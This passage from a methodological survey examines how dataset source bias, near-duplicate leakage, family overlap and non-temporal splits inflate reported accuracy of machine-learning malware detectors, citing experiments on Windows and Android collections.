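Raff, Zak and colleagues (2016), in *An Investigation of Byte N-Gram Features for Malware Classification*, found this fault in Windows malware detectors that use byte n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive bytes. Earlier papers had reported accuracies of 95% or more with these features, and most had combined public malware with benign files from Windows and a few common applications. Raff and colleagues built one large collection, Group A, the same way and obtained another, Group B, from an antivirus company.

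| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious training files | 175,875 from VirusShare, a malware-sharing site | 200,000 from the company |
| Benign training files | 268,236 from Windows XP, 7 and 10; 1,195 from free software | 200,000 from the company, none from Windows |
| Malicious test files | 43,967 from VirusShare | 40,000 from the company |
| Benign test files | 21,854 from Windows 8 | 37,349 from the company |

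They also tested on 81,733 malicious files from another sharing site, Open Malware. Their main model began with the 200,000 six-byte sequences that occurred in the most files, and scored a file by adding up the weights of the sequences it contained. During training, a penalty called the elastic net set most of these weights to zero. The accuracies below average the two classes equally, so guessing would score 50%.

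| Training files | Accuracy on Group A | Accuracy on Group B | Recall on Open Malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 99.6% | 68.1% | 97.2% |
| Group B | 87.0% | 92.5% | 81.2% |

The model trained on Group A looked nearly perfect on files from its own sources but did poorly on the company's, with an accuracy of 68.1%. If it caught 97% of the company's malware, as it did with Open Malware, it flagged about 61% of the company's benign files. The accuracy of the model trained on Group B fell much less, from 92.5% on its own test files to 87.0% on Group A's.

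Raff and colleagues concluded that the Group A model had learned to recognise Windows files and to call everything else malware. Several of the sequences it relied on most were pieces of the text "Microsoft Corporation". The model also wrongly flagged 43% of the programs from one free-software site and 39% of those from two programming toolkits, although it had been trained on all of them. Telling malicious code from benign code should also be harder than it was in cross-validation on Group A, where models using only about 40 sequences reached 94% accuracy, against 72% on Group B.

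High recall on Open Malware was no evidence against this explanation, because that set contains no benign files.

Group B was also an imperfect sample. The model trained on it had recall on Open Malware 11 points below its accuracy on Group B itself, and Raff and colleagues noted that an antivirus company's files reflect its customers and contracts. Their results show that the source of benign files matters a great deal, but they don't establish how well byte n-grams would work on an ordinary user's computer.

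In *What Can N-Grams Learn for Malware Detection?*, Zak, Raff and Nicholas followed this up using the same collections. They trained only on Group B because they judged Group A's benign files unfit for training. The 2016 study had suggested that byte n-grams learn mostly from text and headers, so they trained separate models on the header, the imports, the data and the executable code. The code model scored 88.1% on Group B and 80.5% on Group A, which showed that n-grams can learn from code. But combining the four models did not clearly improve on the best single one, and the researchers suspected that the code sequences mostly carried the same information as the imports and header.

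They also tried sequences of disassembled instructions, such as "push" and "call". For sequences of three instructions, the area under the ROC curve was 0.886 on Group B but 0.406 on Group A, which is worse than guessing. Distinguishing between machine codes that share an instruction name raised the area to 0.683 on Group A and 0.913 on Group B. A test on Group B alone would therefore have shown a much smaller improvement.

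Researchers kept using Windows installations as a source of benign files. Lewis (2022), in *Machine Learning for Static Analysis of Malware*, presents a student project by Ewan Miles that combined these files with malware from VirusShare. A tree-based model was about 98% accurate with 268 header features and almost as accurate with 30 of them. Those 30 include the linker and operating system versions recorded in the header. Lewis takes the 30 to be the fields that differ most between malicious and benign files. They may equally reflect the tools Microsoft uses to build Windows, and only benign files from other publishers could show which explanation is right.

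### Google Play and the Chinese markets

Benign and malicious Android apps in a dataset can unintentionally come from different markets. Arp, Quiring and colleagues examined AndroZoo, which gathers apps from Google Play and many other markets. Roughly 80% of all its apps came from Google Play, but 70% of those that at least ten antivirus products flagged came from Chinese markets. A researcher who selects apps by antivirus verdict alone will therefore get mostly Google Play apps in the benign class and mostly Chinese-market apps in the malicious class.

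To measure the effect, they combined 10,000 benign Google Play apps with 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese markets, Anzhi and AppChina. They then kept the benign apps and replaced the malware with 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. Each malicious app had been flagged by at least ten scanners. They trained the same kind of linear model on Drebin's features and on Opseqs features, which are based on instruction sequences.

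| | Drebin, Chinese-market malware | Drebin, Google Play malware | Opseqs, Chinese-market malware | Opseqs, Google Play malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| Precision | 0.968 | 0.930 | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 0.734 |

Drebin's accuracy barely changed, but the share of malware it missed rose from 3.6% with the Chinese-market malware to 15.4% with the Google Play malware. For every 1,000 malicious and 10,000 benign apps, these figures imply that missed apps rose from 36 to 154 and false alarms from about 32 to about 64. Total errors more than tripled, from 68 to 218, but 218 is only 2% of 11,000 apps.

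The address "play.google.com" was among the five features that pointed most strongly to a benign app. It shows where an app was published, so the model could use it only while the malware came from elsewhere. Recall may also have fallen because malware that gets into Google Play is better disguised than malware in other markets, and so harder to detect even for a model that ignores origin.

Chow and colleagues ran a test that better separates these explanations because it reversed the origins. They collected 15,000 benign and 15,000 malicious apps from Google Play and the same numbers from other markets, then built training sets of 20,000 apps and test sets of 5,000. The table gives F1 for Drebin and two other detectors, MalScan and HCC. MalScan analyses the network of function calls in an app, and HCC is a neural network that also learns from malware family labels.

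| Training set | Test set | Drebin | MalScan | HCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes from Google Play | Same origins | 0.776 | 0.841 | 0.813 |
| Both classes from other markets | Same origins | 0.658 | 0.614 | 0.782 |
| Benign from Google Play, malware from other markets | Same origins | 0.899 | 0.814 | 0.936 |
| Benign from Google Play, malware from other markets | Origins reversed | 0.082 | 0.080 | 0.076 |

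Harder malware alone could not explain scores as low as those in the last row. Flagging every app as malicious would give a higher F1 on any test set with more than about 4% malware. The detectors were treating Google Play apps as benign and apps from elsewhere as malicious, so swapping the origins reversed many of their answers.

Unlike the other detectors, MalScan did not score higher with the origins separated than with Google Play apps alone. But its score collapsed like theirs when the origins were swapped, so a detector can depend on origin even when its ordinary test score looks unremarkable.

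The same imbalance affects the two Android datasets that Chow and colleagues compared. In APIGraph, 99.99% of the benign apps were on Google Play, but only 10% of the malware was, and 82% of the malware came from VirusShare. In Transcendent, 95% of the benign apps and 49% of the malware were on Google Play. Every detector scored higher on APIGraph, and its larger imbalance probably contributed to that, along with its stricter labelling threshold.

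Chow and colleagues recommend drawing benign and malicious apps from the same mix of markets and also reporting results for each market separately. Even with a matched mix, a single average over several markets can hide one where the detector fails. When trained on benign and malicious apps from Google Play, Drebin had an F1 of only 0.265 on apps from other markets.

### When the two classes come from different years

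Age can separate the classes just as origin can. Many malware collections stay unchanged after release, while current benign apps are easy to download, so researchers often compare old malware with new benign apps. *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection* (Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2022) lists six papers with such a gap. One used malware from 2011 to 2017 and benign apps from 2020, and reported 99.5% accuracy.

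Liu and colleagues reproduced the effect with AndroZoo apps. They trained Drebin on equal numbers of malicious and benign apps, scored it by ten-fold cross-validation, and varied the years each class came from.

| Malware | Benign apps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020 | 2010–2020 | 92.4% |
| 2018–2020 | 2018–2020 | 92.6% |
| 2010–2012 | 2010–2012 | 95.4% |
| 2018–2020 | 2010–2012 | 99.1% |
| 2010–2012 | 2018–2020 | 99.3% |

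They then swapped the periods at test time. The model trained on old malware and new benign apps classified only 14% of apps correctly when tested on new malware and old benign apps. The model trained and tested the other way round classified 9% correctly.

This happened because some features indicate an app's age. Google added a component for displaying advertisements to its Android services in 2013, so apps from 2010 to 2012 could hardly contain it. The component was strong evidence that an app was benign when the benign apps were newer, but evidence of malice when the malware was newer. A call that reads the phone's device ID, which Android deprecated in 2017, counted towards malware when the malware was old. When the malware was new, the call counted slightly towards a benign verdict, even though analysts consider reading a device ID risky.

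To prevent this, Kan and colleagues require the malicious and benign files in every test period to come from the same span of time. They want the same for training files. A mismatch only in the training set can teach the model to rely on dates, though it does not make the test itself unfair.

*TESSERACT* also shows that a mismatch can lower a score. The table compares F1 with matched and mismatched periods, using 10% malware in both training and testing. The 2019 figures come from the paper's first version, which used apps from 2014 to 2016, and the 2024 figures come from the extended version, which used apps from 2014 to 2018.

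| Version | Detector | Matched periods | Mismatched periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Drebin | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 2019 | MaMaDroid | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| 2024 | Drebin | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 2024 | DeepDrebin | 0.36 | 0.37 |

For Drebin, the mismatch raised the score by 0.19 in one version and lowered it by 0.17 in the other, probably because a feature tied to dates helps only when the same class is newer in both training and testing. It hurts when the benign test apps come from a period that the model associates with malware, and the exchanged periods of Liu and colleagues are the extreme case. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a dataset is free of this mismatch.

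### Why the fault persists

Copyright keeps most benign programs off the sites that share malware. *RS-Del* (2023), a study of detectors that resist small changes to a file, tried to recreate an older dataset whose files had never been published. It recovered the malware from VirusShare using the published hashes, but found no comparable public source for the benign files, so it collected new ones from a virtual machine.

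Recent work still mixes in sources that hold only one class. The dataset of *Delphi Scanner* (2026), a Windows detector that models sequences of system calls, combines four sources to increase variety and reduce bias. Two of them supply both classes, but VirusShare supplies only malware (20,000 files, 14% of the malware total) and the Windows system folder supplies only benign files (5,000 files, 5% of the benign total). These files add variety within each class, but their origin also reveals their label.

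*SAGEGAN* (2026), which converts programs into images, pairs 10,820 malicious files from the sharing site MalwareBazaar with 20,000 benign files from another public collection. It uses benign files in the same size range as the malware, which removes one difference between the sources but leaves others, such as compilers and publishers. Its three further test sets contain only malware, so they can reveal a loss of recall but cannot show whether the detector would flag unfamiliar benign programs. One of these sets comes from the same collection as the benign files, which makes it more informative than the other two because a file's origin gives the detector less help.

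Even researchers who set out to collect new files run into this limit. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) used a large language model to write detection rules from behaviour reports, which record what a program did when run in isolation. Their main experiments used files from BODMAS, which was published years before the language model's training ended, so the model might already have seen them. To check, they gathered reports on 4,896 malicious programs first seen in 2026, using 4,307 to generate rules and the other 589 to test them. Recall was 93.9%, close to the 94.2% on BODMAS.

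Saul and colleagues' source, MalwareBazaar, lists only malware, and they could not collect new benign files. Instead they discarded any rule that matched one of 7,006 benign files from BODMAS, all first seen by September 2019. A rule that describes something common to all recent software could pass that filter, since no program from 2019 would match it, and it would also catch malware from 2026. The experiment supports their conclusion that memorised files do not explain their results, but it does not measure how many benign programs from 2026 the rules would flag. On BODMAS, the corresponding false positive rate was 1.6%.

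Some researchers have found better sources. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) collected benign files by installing all the community-maintained packages of Chocolatey, a software catalogue for Windows, on a clean machine. The 16,611 files had signatures from more than 1,400 publishers, so a detector could not identify the benign class by a single company's name. *RS-Del* used a second dataset, sampled from VirusTotal's live feed over two weeks in 2020. Taking benign and malicious files from one feed over a short period limits differences between them in origin and date, although the files that people submit to VirusTotal are not a random sample of those on their computers.

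### Testing for a source effect

A researcher can check whether the features reveal a file's origin by training a model to predict it. The files should all belong to one class, for example benign programs from Windows, from Chocolatey and from a company's computers. If all the malware came from one source and all the benign files from another, predicting the source would be the same task as predicting the label, so the test would not isolate the effect of origin. An area under the ROC curve near 0.5 for each pair of sources means that the model found little trace of origin. A value near 1 means that a detector could use origin to classify files, though it may not do so. Sources may also differ for legitimate reasons, such as offering different kinds of program.

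A more direct test is to train on all but one benign source, measure the false positive rate on the excluded source, and repeat this for each source in turn. The decision threshold must stay fixed, because choosing a new one for each source would hide increases in the false positive rate. Merging all the sources and cross-validating can't replace this test, as Raff and colleagues point out, because every fold then contains the same biases.

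Researchers also need to report false positive rates separately for each source. In Group A, the 1,195 free programs made up 0.4% of the benign training files. Wrongly flagging 43% of them would add about 514 false alarms and raise the false positive rate across all 269,431 benign files by less than 0.2 percentage points. The overall rate could therefore be very low even if the detector failed on software from almost every publisher except Microsoft.

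If both sources can supply both classes, reversing which source supplies which class, as Chow and colleagues did, is a more severe test. It shows how far a detector relies on origin, but the score doesn't estimate performance in use, where such a complete reversal is unlikely.

Inspecting the features with the most weight can show what the detector has learned, as it did with "Microsoft Corporation" and "play.google.com". Arp, Quiring and colleagues recommend this, and advise researchers to decide beforehand what the detector should learn, because the same correlation can be a valid signal for one purpose and an artefact for another. The method works best when features have readable names. In an EMBER vector, a heavily weighted bin may not show which imported function was responsible.

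Deleting a suspicious feature rarely fixes the problem. When Raff and colleagues varied how they selected and counted byte sequences, up to half of the sequences in the final model changed with no noticeable effect on accuracy. A model trained without the text "Microsoft Corporation" may instead use a linker version or a fragment of a copyright notice that carries the same information. After removing a feature, the researcher therefore has to retrain the detector and measure its false positive rate on the excluded source again.

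## Why can a random split make detection look easier than it is?

A random split can put variants of the same malware in both the training and test sets, even when the malicious and benign files come from the same markets and years. Malware authors create these variants by recompiling old code, changing a server address or wrapping the same program in a new packer, and malware collections contain many of them. A detector trained on one variant can often recognise the others without learning much that would help it detect unfamiliar malware.

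Suppose a family has five members and a researcher assigns each file to training with a probability of 80%. If one member lands in the test set, the chance that the other four do too, leaving it with no relative in training, is 0.2 to the fourth power, or 0.16%. For a family of two the chance is 20%, and for a family of ten it is about one in two million. Ten-fold cross-validation trains on 90% of the files, which lowers the chance for a family of five to 0.01%.

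How much this inflates a score depends on how many test files have relatives in training, and on how much easier those files are to classify. Let L be the share of test files with a relative in training, A the accuracy on them and B the accuracy on the rest:

measured accuracy = L·A + (1 − L)·B = B + L·(A − B)

If half the test files have a relative in the training set, and the model classifies 99% of those and 80% of the others correctly, the measured accuracy is 89.5%, which is 9.5 points above its accuracy on unrelated files. If it classifies 99% of both groups correctly, the overlap doesn't affect the measured accuracy. Researchers have found both outcomes.

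### Several records of one program

Overlap is greatest when a dataset holds several records of the same program. A program file gives only one static feature vector, but researchers who observe running programs often record each one repeatedly. *Malware Detection Through Memory Analysis* (Nassar, 2026) used CIC-MalMem-2022, a public dataset whose features describe the contents of a computer's memory. Its creators ran 2,916 malicious programs in a virtual machine and copied the machine's memory every 15 seconds, up to ten times per program. This produced 29,298 malware records, about ten for each program.

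Nassar split the records 80/20 at random, preserving the proportions of the classes but ignoring which program each record came from. The chosen model, a set of gradient-boosted trees built with XGBoost, classified 99.98% of the test records correctly. Nassar acknowledges that records of one program fell on both sides of the split, so the model may have learned traits of particular programs and then been tested on the same programs. The benign records had a related problem because the dataset's creators had added artificial ones with SMOTE, some of which may have been interpolated between a training record and a test record.

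The solution is to split the programs instead of the records. The researcher picks 80% of the programs at random for training, and all the records from a program go into the same set. Nassar proposes this for future work, but notes that it is possible only for the malware, because the benign records don't identify the program they came from.

Grouping records by program also shows how little independent data there is. A fifth of the malware is about 5,860 records but only about 583 programs. If a detector tends to catch or miss all of a program's records together, a recall of 98% has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.2 if the records are treated as independent.

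*When Benign Is Unverified* reports the grouped test on the same dataset. In random five-fold cross-validation, 99.9% of the malware test records had another record of the same program in the training data. Holding out whole programs, and then whole families, made no real difference. The area under the ROC curve stayed at 0.9998 or above for both a logistic regression and a random forest, and accuracy fell by at most about 0.1 points.

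Near-total overlap had no effect here because the benign records came from a busier computer, a difference between the classes that had nothing to do with particular programs. The average number of shared libraries loaded per process gave an ROC area of 0.997 by itself, and a single cutoff on it classified 98.7% of all records correctly. The most important feature in Nassar's model, the number of Windows services, has the same weakness. About 98% of the benign records show exactly 395 or 392 services, while 93% of the malware records show exactly 389. A score can therefore stay high after grouping and still depend on a spurious feature.

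### Near-duplicates that file hashes miss

Two different files can also be almost the same program. Collectors usually remove copies by comparing file hashes, which are short values computed from every byte of a file. This finds only identical files, because changing a single byte changes the hash. Suppose two Android apps differ only in their signing certificate and version number. Their hashes differ, so the collector keeps both, but a detector that reads only the code receives the same input twice.

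In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, Larson and Leach (2026) looked for such copies in ten collections of programs converted to images. In most of them, each byte becomes a grey pixel and the pixels fill rows of a fixed width. Papers that use these collections routinely report accuracies of 97% to 99%. For most of the collections, though, the task is to name the family or type of a malicious program, not to detect malware by separating malicious programs from benign ones. Of the seven collections on which Larson and Leach retrained models, only AndroDex is a detection task.

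They compared the images instead of the files. Two images were exact copies if every pixel matched. To find near-duplicates, they computed a perceptual hash for each image, a 64-bit summary that changes little when the picture changes little, and matched images whose hashes differed in at most four bits. They also merged chains of matches, so if A matched B and B matched C, all three belonged to one group. They counted a test image as leaked if its group included a training image.

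A four-bit limit could have grouped unrelated programs, so Larson and Leach checked it on MOTIF, a collection of 3,095 malicious Windows files. They compared the files behind the images using TLSH, which measures how much two files differ in their bytes. The median difference was 1 for images with identical summaries, 4 for images one to four bits apart, and 280 for other pairs from the same family. The limit therefore grouped copies of the same program, not just programs from the same family.

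In the published MaleVis split, 50.6% of test images had a copy or near-copy in training. Only 5.1% had an exact copy, so a search for identical images would have missed most of the leakage. MalNet-Tiny contains no repeated file hashes, yet 14.9% of its test images match a training image pixel for pixel. In MaleX, which has more than a million Windows programs with unique hashes, 13.3% of the images have an identical copy. About 17,000 of those images belong to groups of identical images that come from both malicious and benign programs, so no model given only the images can classify all of them correctly.

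Larson and Leach then trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on two kinds of split. One was an ordinary random 80/20 split. For the other, they first reduced each group of near-duplicates to one image. The table gives accuracy in percent and the drop in percentage points, with its 95% interval.

| Collection | What the model predicts | Test images with a copy or near-copy in training | Random split | Duplicates removed | Drop |
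|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malimg | Family | 33% | 99.6 | 99.1 | 0.5 ± 0.6 |
| Dumpware10 | Family | 14.6% | 98.0 | 96.7 | 1.3 ± 1.4 |
| AndroDex | Benign or malicious | 44.3% | 96.3 | 92.7 | 3.7 ± 1.0 |
| Virus-MNIST | Cluster of similar files | Not measured | 92.3 | 87.1 | 5.3 ± 2.0 |
| MaleVis | Family | 50.6% | 96.4 | 90.3 | 6.1 ± 2.5 |
| MalNet-Tiny | Type of malware | 36.2% | 78.7 | 70.3 | 8.4 ± 1.9 |
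| MOTIF | Family | Not measured | 63.4 | 52.9 | 10.5 ± 2.2 |

The leakage figures are for the published splits of Dumpware10, MaleVis and MalNet-Tiny and for random splits of Malimg and AndroDex. Two other networks showed similar drops, although for AndroDex only the ResNet-50 drop was clearly above zero.

Removing duplicates also shrinks the training set. MaleVis lost 58% of its images, so its lower accuracy might have come from having less training data. To test this, Larson and Leach kept the deduplicated test set fixed and removed every relative of a test image from the remaining pool. They then drew pairs of equal-sized training sets from that pool, one with a single image per group and one with duplicates. The sets with duplicates were never significantly more accurate, and at full size they were 4.7 points worse on MaleVis. Training on the entire pool, with up to 2.3 times as many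 images, changed accuracy by less than 1.3 points. The drop therefore came from removing the overlap between test and training images, not from shrinking the training set.

Larson and Leach also compared the model's accuracy on leaked test images with its accuracy on the rest within one random split, without retraining and after adjusting for differences in family mix. Accuracy was 21 points higher on the leaked images in MalNet-Tiny and 33 points higher in MOTIF. On MalNet-Tiny's published split, the gap was 22 points and 36.2% of images had leaked. Multiplying the gap by the leaked share, as in the formula above, gives an inflation of about 8 points, close to the 8.4 found by retraining. Memorisation may not explain the whole gap, because the images with many near-copies may also be the most typical of their families.

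The formula also explains why accuracy barely changed on Malimg, even though about a third of the test images had leaked. Malimg's families look so distinct that a much simpler model reached 98.4% on the random split using thumbnails of 32 by 32 pixels. Images without a copy in training were nearly as easy to classify as those with one. However, deduplication left three Malimg families with no test images. The average F1 across families fell by 2.2 points, with an interval of 5.4 points either way, so the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate effect on the smaller families.

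### Where removing duplicates changed little

The amount of duplication depends on how the detector represents a file. MOTIF supplies EMBER feature vectors for the same programs that Larson and Leach turned into images. Only 2.2% of the vectors had a near-duplicate, against 19.7% of the images. These two figures use different measures of similarity, but exact copies were also rarer among the vectors (0.1%) than the images (2.2%). Larson and Leach explain that shared headers, padding and the code added by packers produce almost identical textures in the images. Removing the near-duplicate vectors did not lower accuracy. Gradient-boosted trees using the vectors named the right family for 73.9% of files, against 63.6% for the image network.

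This is encouraging for detectors built on EMBER features, but MOTIF is a favourable case because duplicates had already been removed and its files are spread over 454 families. A larger collection with thousands of files from one family could contain many more matching vectors.

Larson and Leach also split the MOTIF images by date, training on malware that appeared up to January 2020 and testing on 299 later files. Only 2.3% of the test images had a near-duplicate in training, compared with about 18% in random splits with the same number of files per family. Accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 45.4% for the random splits. Less leakage would account for only about 5 points of that 25-point gap (the 16-point reduction in leakage multiplied by the 33-point advantage of leaked images), so most of the gap probably came from changes in the malware itself.

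Zhao, Li and colleagues (2021) studied duplicate apps in *On the Impact of Sample Duplication in Machine-Learning-Based Android Malware Detection*. In the malware collection released with Drebin, 40% of apps share their compiled code with at least one other app, and in the FakeInstaller family 82% do. Zhao and colleagues removed the duplicates from the collection, which left 3,559 of 5,560 apps, and drew another 3,559 at random from the full collection for comparison. They added an equal number of benign apps to each set and ran ten-fold cross-validation with Drebin's features.

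The F1 for malware was 95.7% without the copies and 96.8% with them. Zhao and colleagues repeated this on two other collections and with two looser definitions of a copy, which required only the same sequence of instructions or the same calls to system functions. Precision, recall and F1 never differed by more than 1.32 points, and the team concluded that duplicates only marginally affect this kind of detector.

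Removing copies seems to have had a small effect on these collections, with two qualifications. First, the set without copies still contained duplicates, because apps with different code can have the same feature vector. Duplicates made up 26.7% of its malware vectors, against 56.7% in the comparison set. The loosest definition of a copy cut duplicate vectors to 11.9%, against 43.9% in its comparison set, and F1 still differed by only 1.1 points. Second, when scores are this high, a small change in points can be a large change in errors. Removing copies lowered recall from 95.8% to 94.9%, which means the detector missed about a fifth more malware.

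In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested only on files from the set without copies and varied the training files. F1 was 95.1% when the training malware contained no copies and 94.8% when half of it came from the apps they had set aside as copies. This agrees with Larson and Leach's finding that extra copies add little to training.

In *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024) matched apps by their feature vectors instead of their code. They found that a significant share of the apps in a test set can have the same or nearly the same feature vector as a training app. In two case studies, this leakage inflated the measured performance, and in one it would have led researchers to a different conclusion.

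*Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) describes a similar filter, which picks an app at random and removes every other app within a set distance of it. The filter removed almost half of the malware but far fewer benign apps, and most detectors scored lower on the filtered test set. Since the removed apps were mostly malware, they would have inflated recall more than they lowered the false positive rate. Such a filter also reduces the malware share of a test set, which lowers precision.

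A test set can reasonably include near-copies of training files, because users also encounter slightly altered versions of known malware, and catching them is useful. But the number of copies in a collection depends on how it was gathered and may differ from what users encounter. Researchers can therefore report recall separately for test files with and without a match in the training set. They should look for matches in the data the model receives, whether that is an image, a list of strings or a feature vector.

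### Families on both sides of the split

Even after researchers remove near-duplicates, a random split leaves members of most families in both the training and test sets. The score then measures how well a detector recognises new members of families it has seen. To measure how well it detects new families, researchers need a family-disjoint split, which puts each family entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set.

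In *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?*, Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023) examined how well training on one malware family helps a model detect others. They took 10,000 malicious files from each of 184 common families, using 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. For each family, they trained a separate MalConv model, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, on the 8,000 training files and 8,000 benign files from EMBER 2018. They then measured each model's recall on all 184 families. Training on some families helped the model recognise many others, while training on other families helped with almost none.

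They then used this table to build family-disjoint splits of a chosen difficulty. The target recall was 0.9 for easy splits, 0.5 for medium and 0.25 for hard. The search works as follows:

1. List every pair of a training family and a test family whose recall is within 0.05 of the target.
2. Draw a pair from the list at random, and discard it if the split already uses either family.
3. Compare the new training family with every test family chosen so far, and the new test family with every training family chosen so far. Discard the pair if any of these recalls is too far from the target.
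4. Otherwise add the pair, and continue until there are ten training families and ten test families.
5. If the search stalls, widen the permitted distance by 0.05 and try again.

Suppose a detector trained on family A has a recall of 0.27 on family X and 0.60 on family Y. In a hard split, A can be a training family and X a test family. Y can't then be a test family, even if training on another of the training families gives a recall of 0.25 on it, because training on A makes Y too easy to detect.

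Patel and colleagues made ten splits at each level and tested four detectors on them. XGBoost used EMBER's feature vectors, and the other three took raw bytes as input. MalConvGCT is an extended version of MalConv. The "ordinary" row gives results without the family restriction, and all figures are percentages.

| Split | XGBoost | Byte n-grams | MalConv | MalConvGCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.64 | 94.87 | 91.14 | 93.29 |
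| Easy | 99.08 | 79.48 | 85.88 | 83.43 |
| Medium | 90.80 | 66.06 | 63.81 | 61.51 |
| Hard | 72.80 | 58.52 | 44.73 | 33.49 |

XGBoost fell from 99.64% to 72.80% on the hard splits, even though the search had used only MalConv's results. The families that MalConv had trouble generalising to were therefore also hard for XGBoost, which uses very different features. Patel and colleagues call the figures accuracy, but half of each test set appears to be benign, so a program that flagged nothing would score 50%. The scores of 44.73% and 33.49% are below that and look more like recall. If the 72.80% is accuracy, and XGBoost flagged no benign files, its recall on the hard splits was only about 46%.

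These figures don't estimate accuracy in the field, because the search chose the training and test families according to how badly a detector trained on the first would do on the second. No family appears in both sets at any of the three levels, yet XGBoost's score ranges from 99.08% on the easy splits to 72.80% on the hard ones. A recall target between 0.5 and 0.25 would probably have given an intermediate score. New malware families aren't selected to produce a recall of 0.25, and a detector in use would normally have trained on far more than ten families. The benign and malicious files also came from different sources, which may have made every split easier than it should be.

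Patel and colleagues designed the hard splits to compare detectors, and the difficulty helps because it makes real improvements easier to tell from chance. If an improvement removed a tenth of XGBoost's errors on 40,000 test files, there would be 14 fewer errors at the ordinary score, which chance could easily produce, and 1,088 fewer at the hard score. But the detector that does better on hard splits may not be the better one in use. MalConvGCT scored about 2 points higher than MalConv in the ordinary test and 11 points lower on the hard splits.

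Two simpler ways of choosing families worked less well. Training on the five families that had generalised best gave an average recall of about 70%, but recall varied greatly between test families. Training on the ten that had generalised worst produced a model that detected those ten almost perfectly but detected hardly anything else.

To estimate performance on new families, researchers can exclude families from training at random and repeat the experiment with different choices. They can also test on families that were absent from training for a reason unrelated to the detector's scores, as Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023) did in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*. They trained on 670 families with 100 files each and kept 18,000 files for testing from 1,500 other families with fewer than 100 collected files each. They found that models generalised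 better to unseen data when every family supplied the same number of training files. Because the unseen families were rarer, they may not represent new families in general.

Family-disjoint splits depend on accurate family labels. Researchers usually get these labels from AVClass, a tool that extracts a family name from antivirus verdicts. *When Benign Is Unverified* cites a comparison with expert labels in which AVClass named the right family for only 46.8% of files. The labels also change over time. When Dambra and colleagues queried the verdicts again 54 days after collection ended, 9.7% of their files had a different family label. Labeling errors matter most when two related files receive different family names, because the files can then end up on opposite sides of the split.

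Benign programs can be related too, as successive versions of one app are, but AVClass doesn't give them family names. A split that separates only malware families can put version 1 of a benign program in the training set and version 2 in the test set, which makes the false positive rate look lower than it would be on unfamiliar software. Grouping benign files by package name or publisher reduces this problem.

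A family-disjoint test can also understate a detector's performance, because most detectors are used on a mixture of known and new families. If recall is 99% on known families and 70% on new ones, and a tenth of the malware belongs to new families, overall recall is 96.1%. If half does, overall recall is 84.5%. Reporting the two rates separately lets readers calculate the result for their own mixture. Estimating that mixture requires knowing when each family first appeared.

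## What changes when test files must be newer than training files?

A detector in use scans only files that arrive after training, but a random split mixes older and newer files in both the training and test sets. Suppose a collection covers January to December, and a new family of banking malware first appears in November. A random 80/20 split puts about four fifths of the family's files in the training set, so the model learns the family before the test begins. A detector trained in October and used in November would have had no examples of it.

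Benign software changes too. New versions of Windows and Android add system functions, and a model trained on files from the whole year learns that benign programs use them. A model trained in August may flag the first benign programs that call a function introduced in September.

Cross-validation also trains on files newer than the test files. If the files are spread evenly over five years, about 80% of the training files are newer than a test file from the end of the first year. Averaged over all test files, half the training files are newer.

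The remedy is a temporal split, in which every training file is older than every test file. The researcher picks a cut-off date, trains on files from before it and tests on files from after it. The malicious and benign files can still come from different years, a mismatch that raised Drebin's accuracy from about 92% to 99% in experiments by Liu and colleagues.

Concept drift is change over time in the files a detector scans, which makes a trained model less accurate. A random split hides this drift because the training and test sets contain the same mixture of old and new files.

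### Early tests of the rule

In *Machine Learning-Based Malware Detection for Android Applications* (2014), Allix, Bissyandé and colleagues used about 200,000 Android apps built from August 2011 onwards to measure this effect. They trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, on the first month's apps and tested it on each later month. For comparison, they trained another on the same numbers of malicious and benign apps drawn at random from the whole period, so the size and mix of the training set could not explain any difference in results.

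With the random training set, precision and recall stayed between 0.5 and 0.85. With the first month's apps as the training set, performance dropped considerably as the test months got later. Allix and colleagues repeated the experiment using each month in turn for training. Precision averaged about 0.8 and stayed fairly stable, while recall fell over time. The detectors could still recognise the kinds of malware they had learned, but those kinds made up a shrinking share of the malware in circulation.

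The team also trained on each month and tested on earlier ones. Performance again fell as the gap grew, so newer training data is not better in itself. The random training set did well because it included apps from the same months as the test apps. *Are Your Training Datasets Yet Relevant?* (Allix, Bissyandé and Klein, 2015) is a peer-reviewed version of this work.

The training labels, like the training files, must predate the test files. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) add this rule about labels in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, and credit the rule about files to earlier work by Kolter. Every scanner might pass a malicious program when someone first submits it in March, and 30 of them might flag it in September. If an experiment simulates training a detector in April but uses the September label, the detector benefits from knowledge that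 nobody had in April.

Miller and colleagues evaluated a malware detector on 1.1 million programs submitted to VirusTotal over two and a half years, using static features and recorded behaviour. They retrained the detector every week and tested it on the following week's files. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, it caught 72% of the malware when trained with the labels available at the time, and 91% when trained with labels obtained months later. The test files were newer than the training files in both cases, so a study can meet that requirement and still overstate recall by 19 percentage points.

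### From 0.85 to 0.47 on Android apps

Kan and colleagues compared ways of splitting their 2014–2018 Android collection by time. Malware made up 10% of both the training and test sets. The table gives F1 scores.

| Division of the apps | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation over all five years | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Test apps both older and newer than the training apps | 0.64 | 0.62 |
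| Training on 2014, testing on 2015–2018 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

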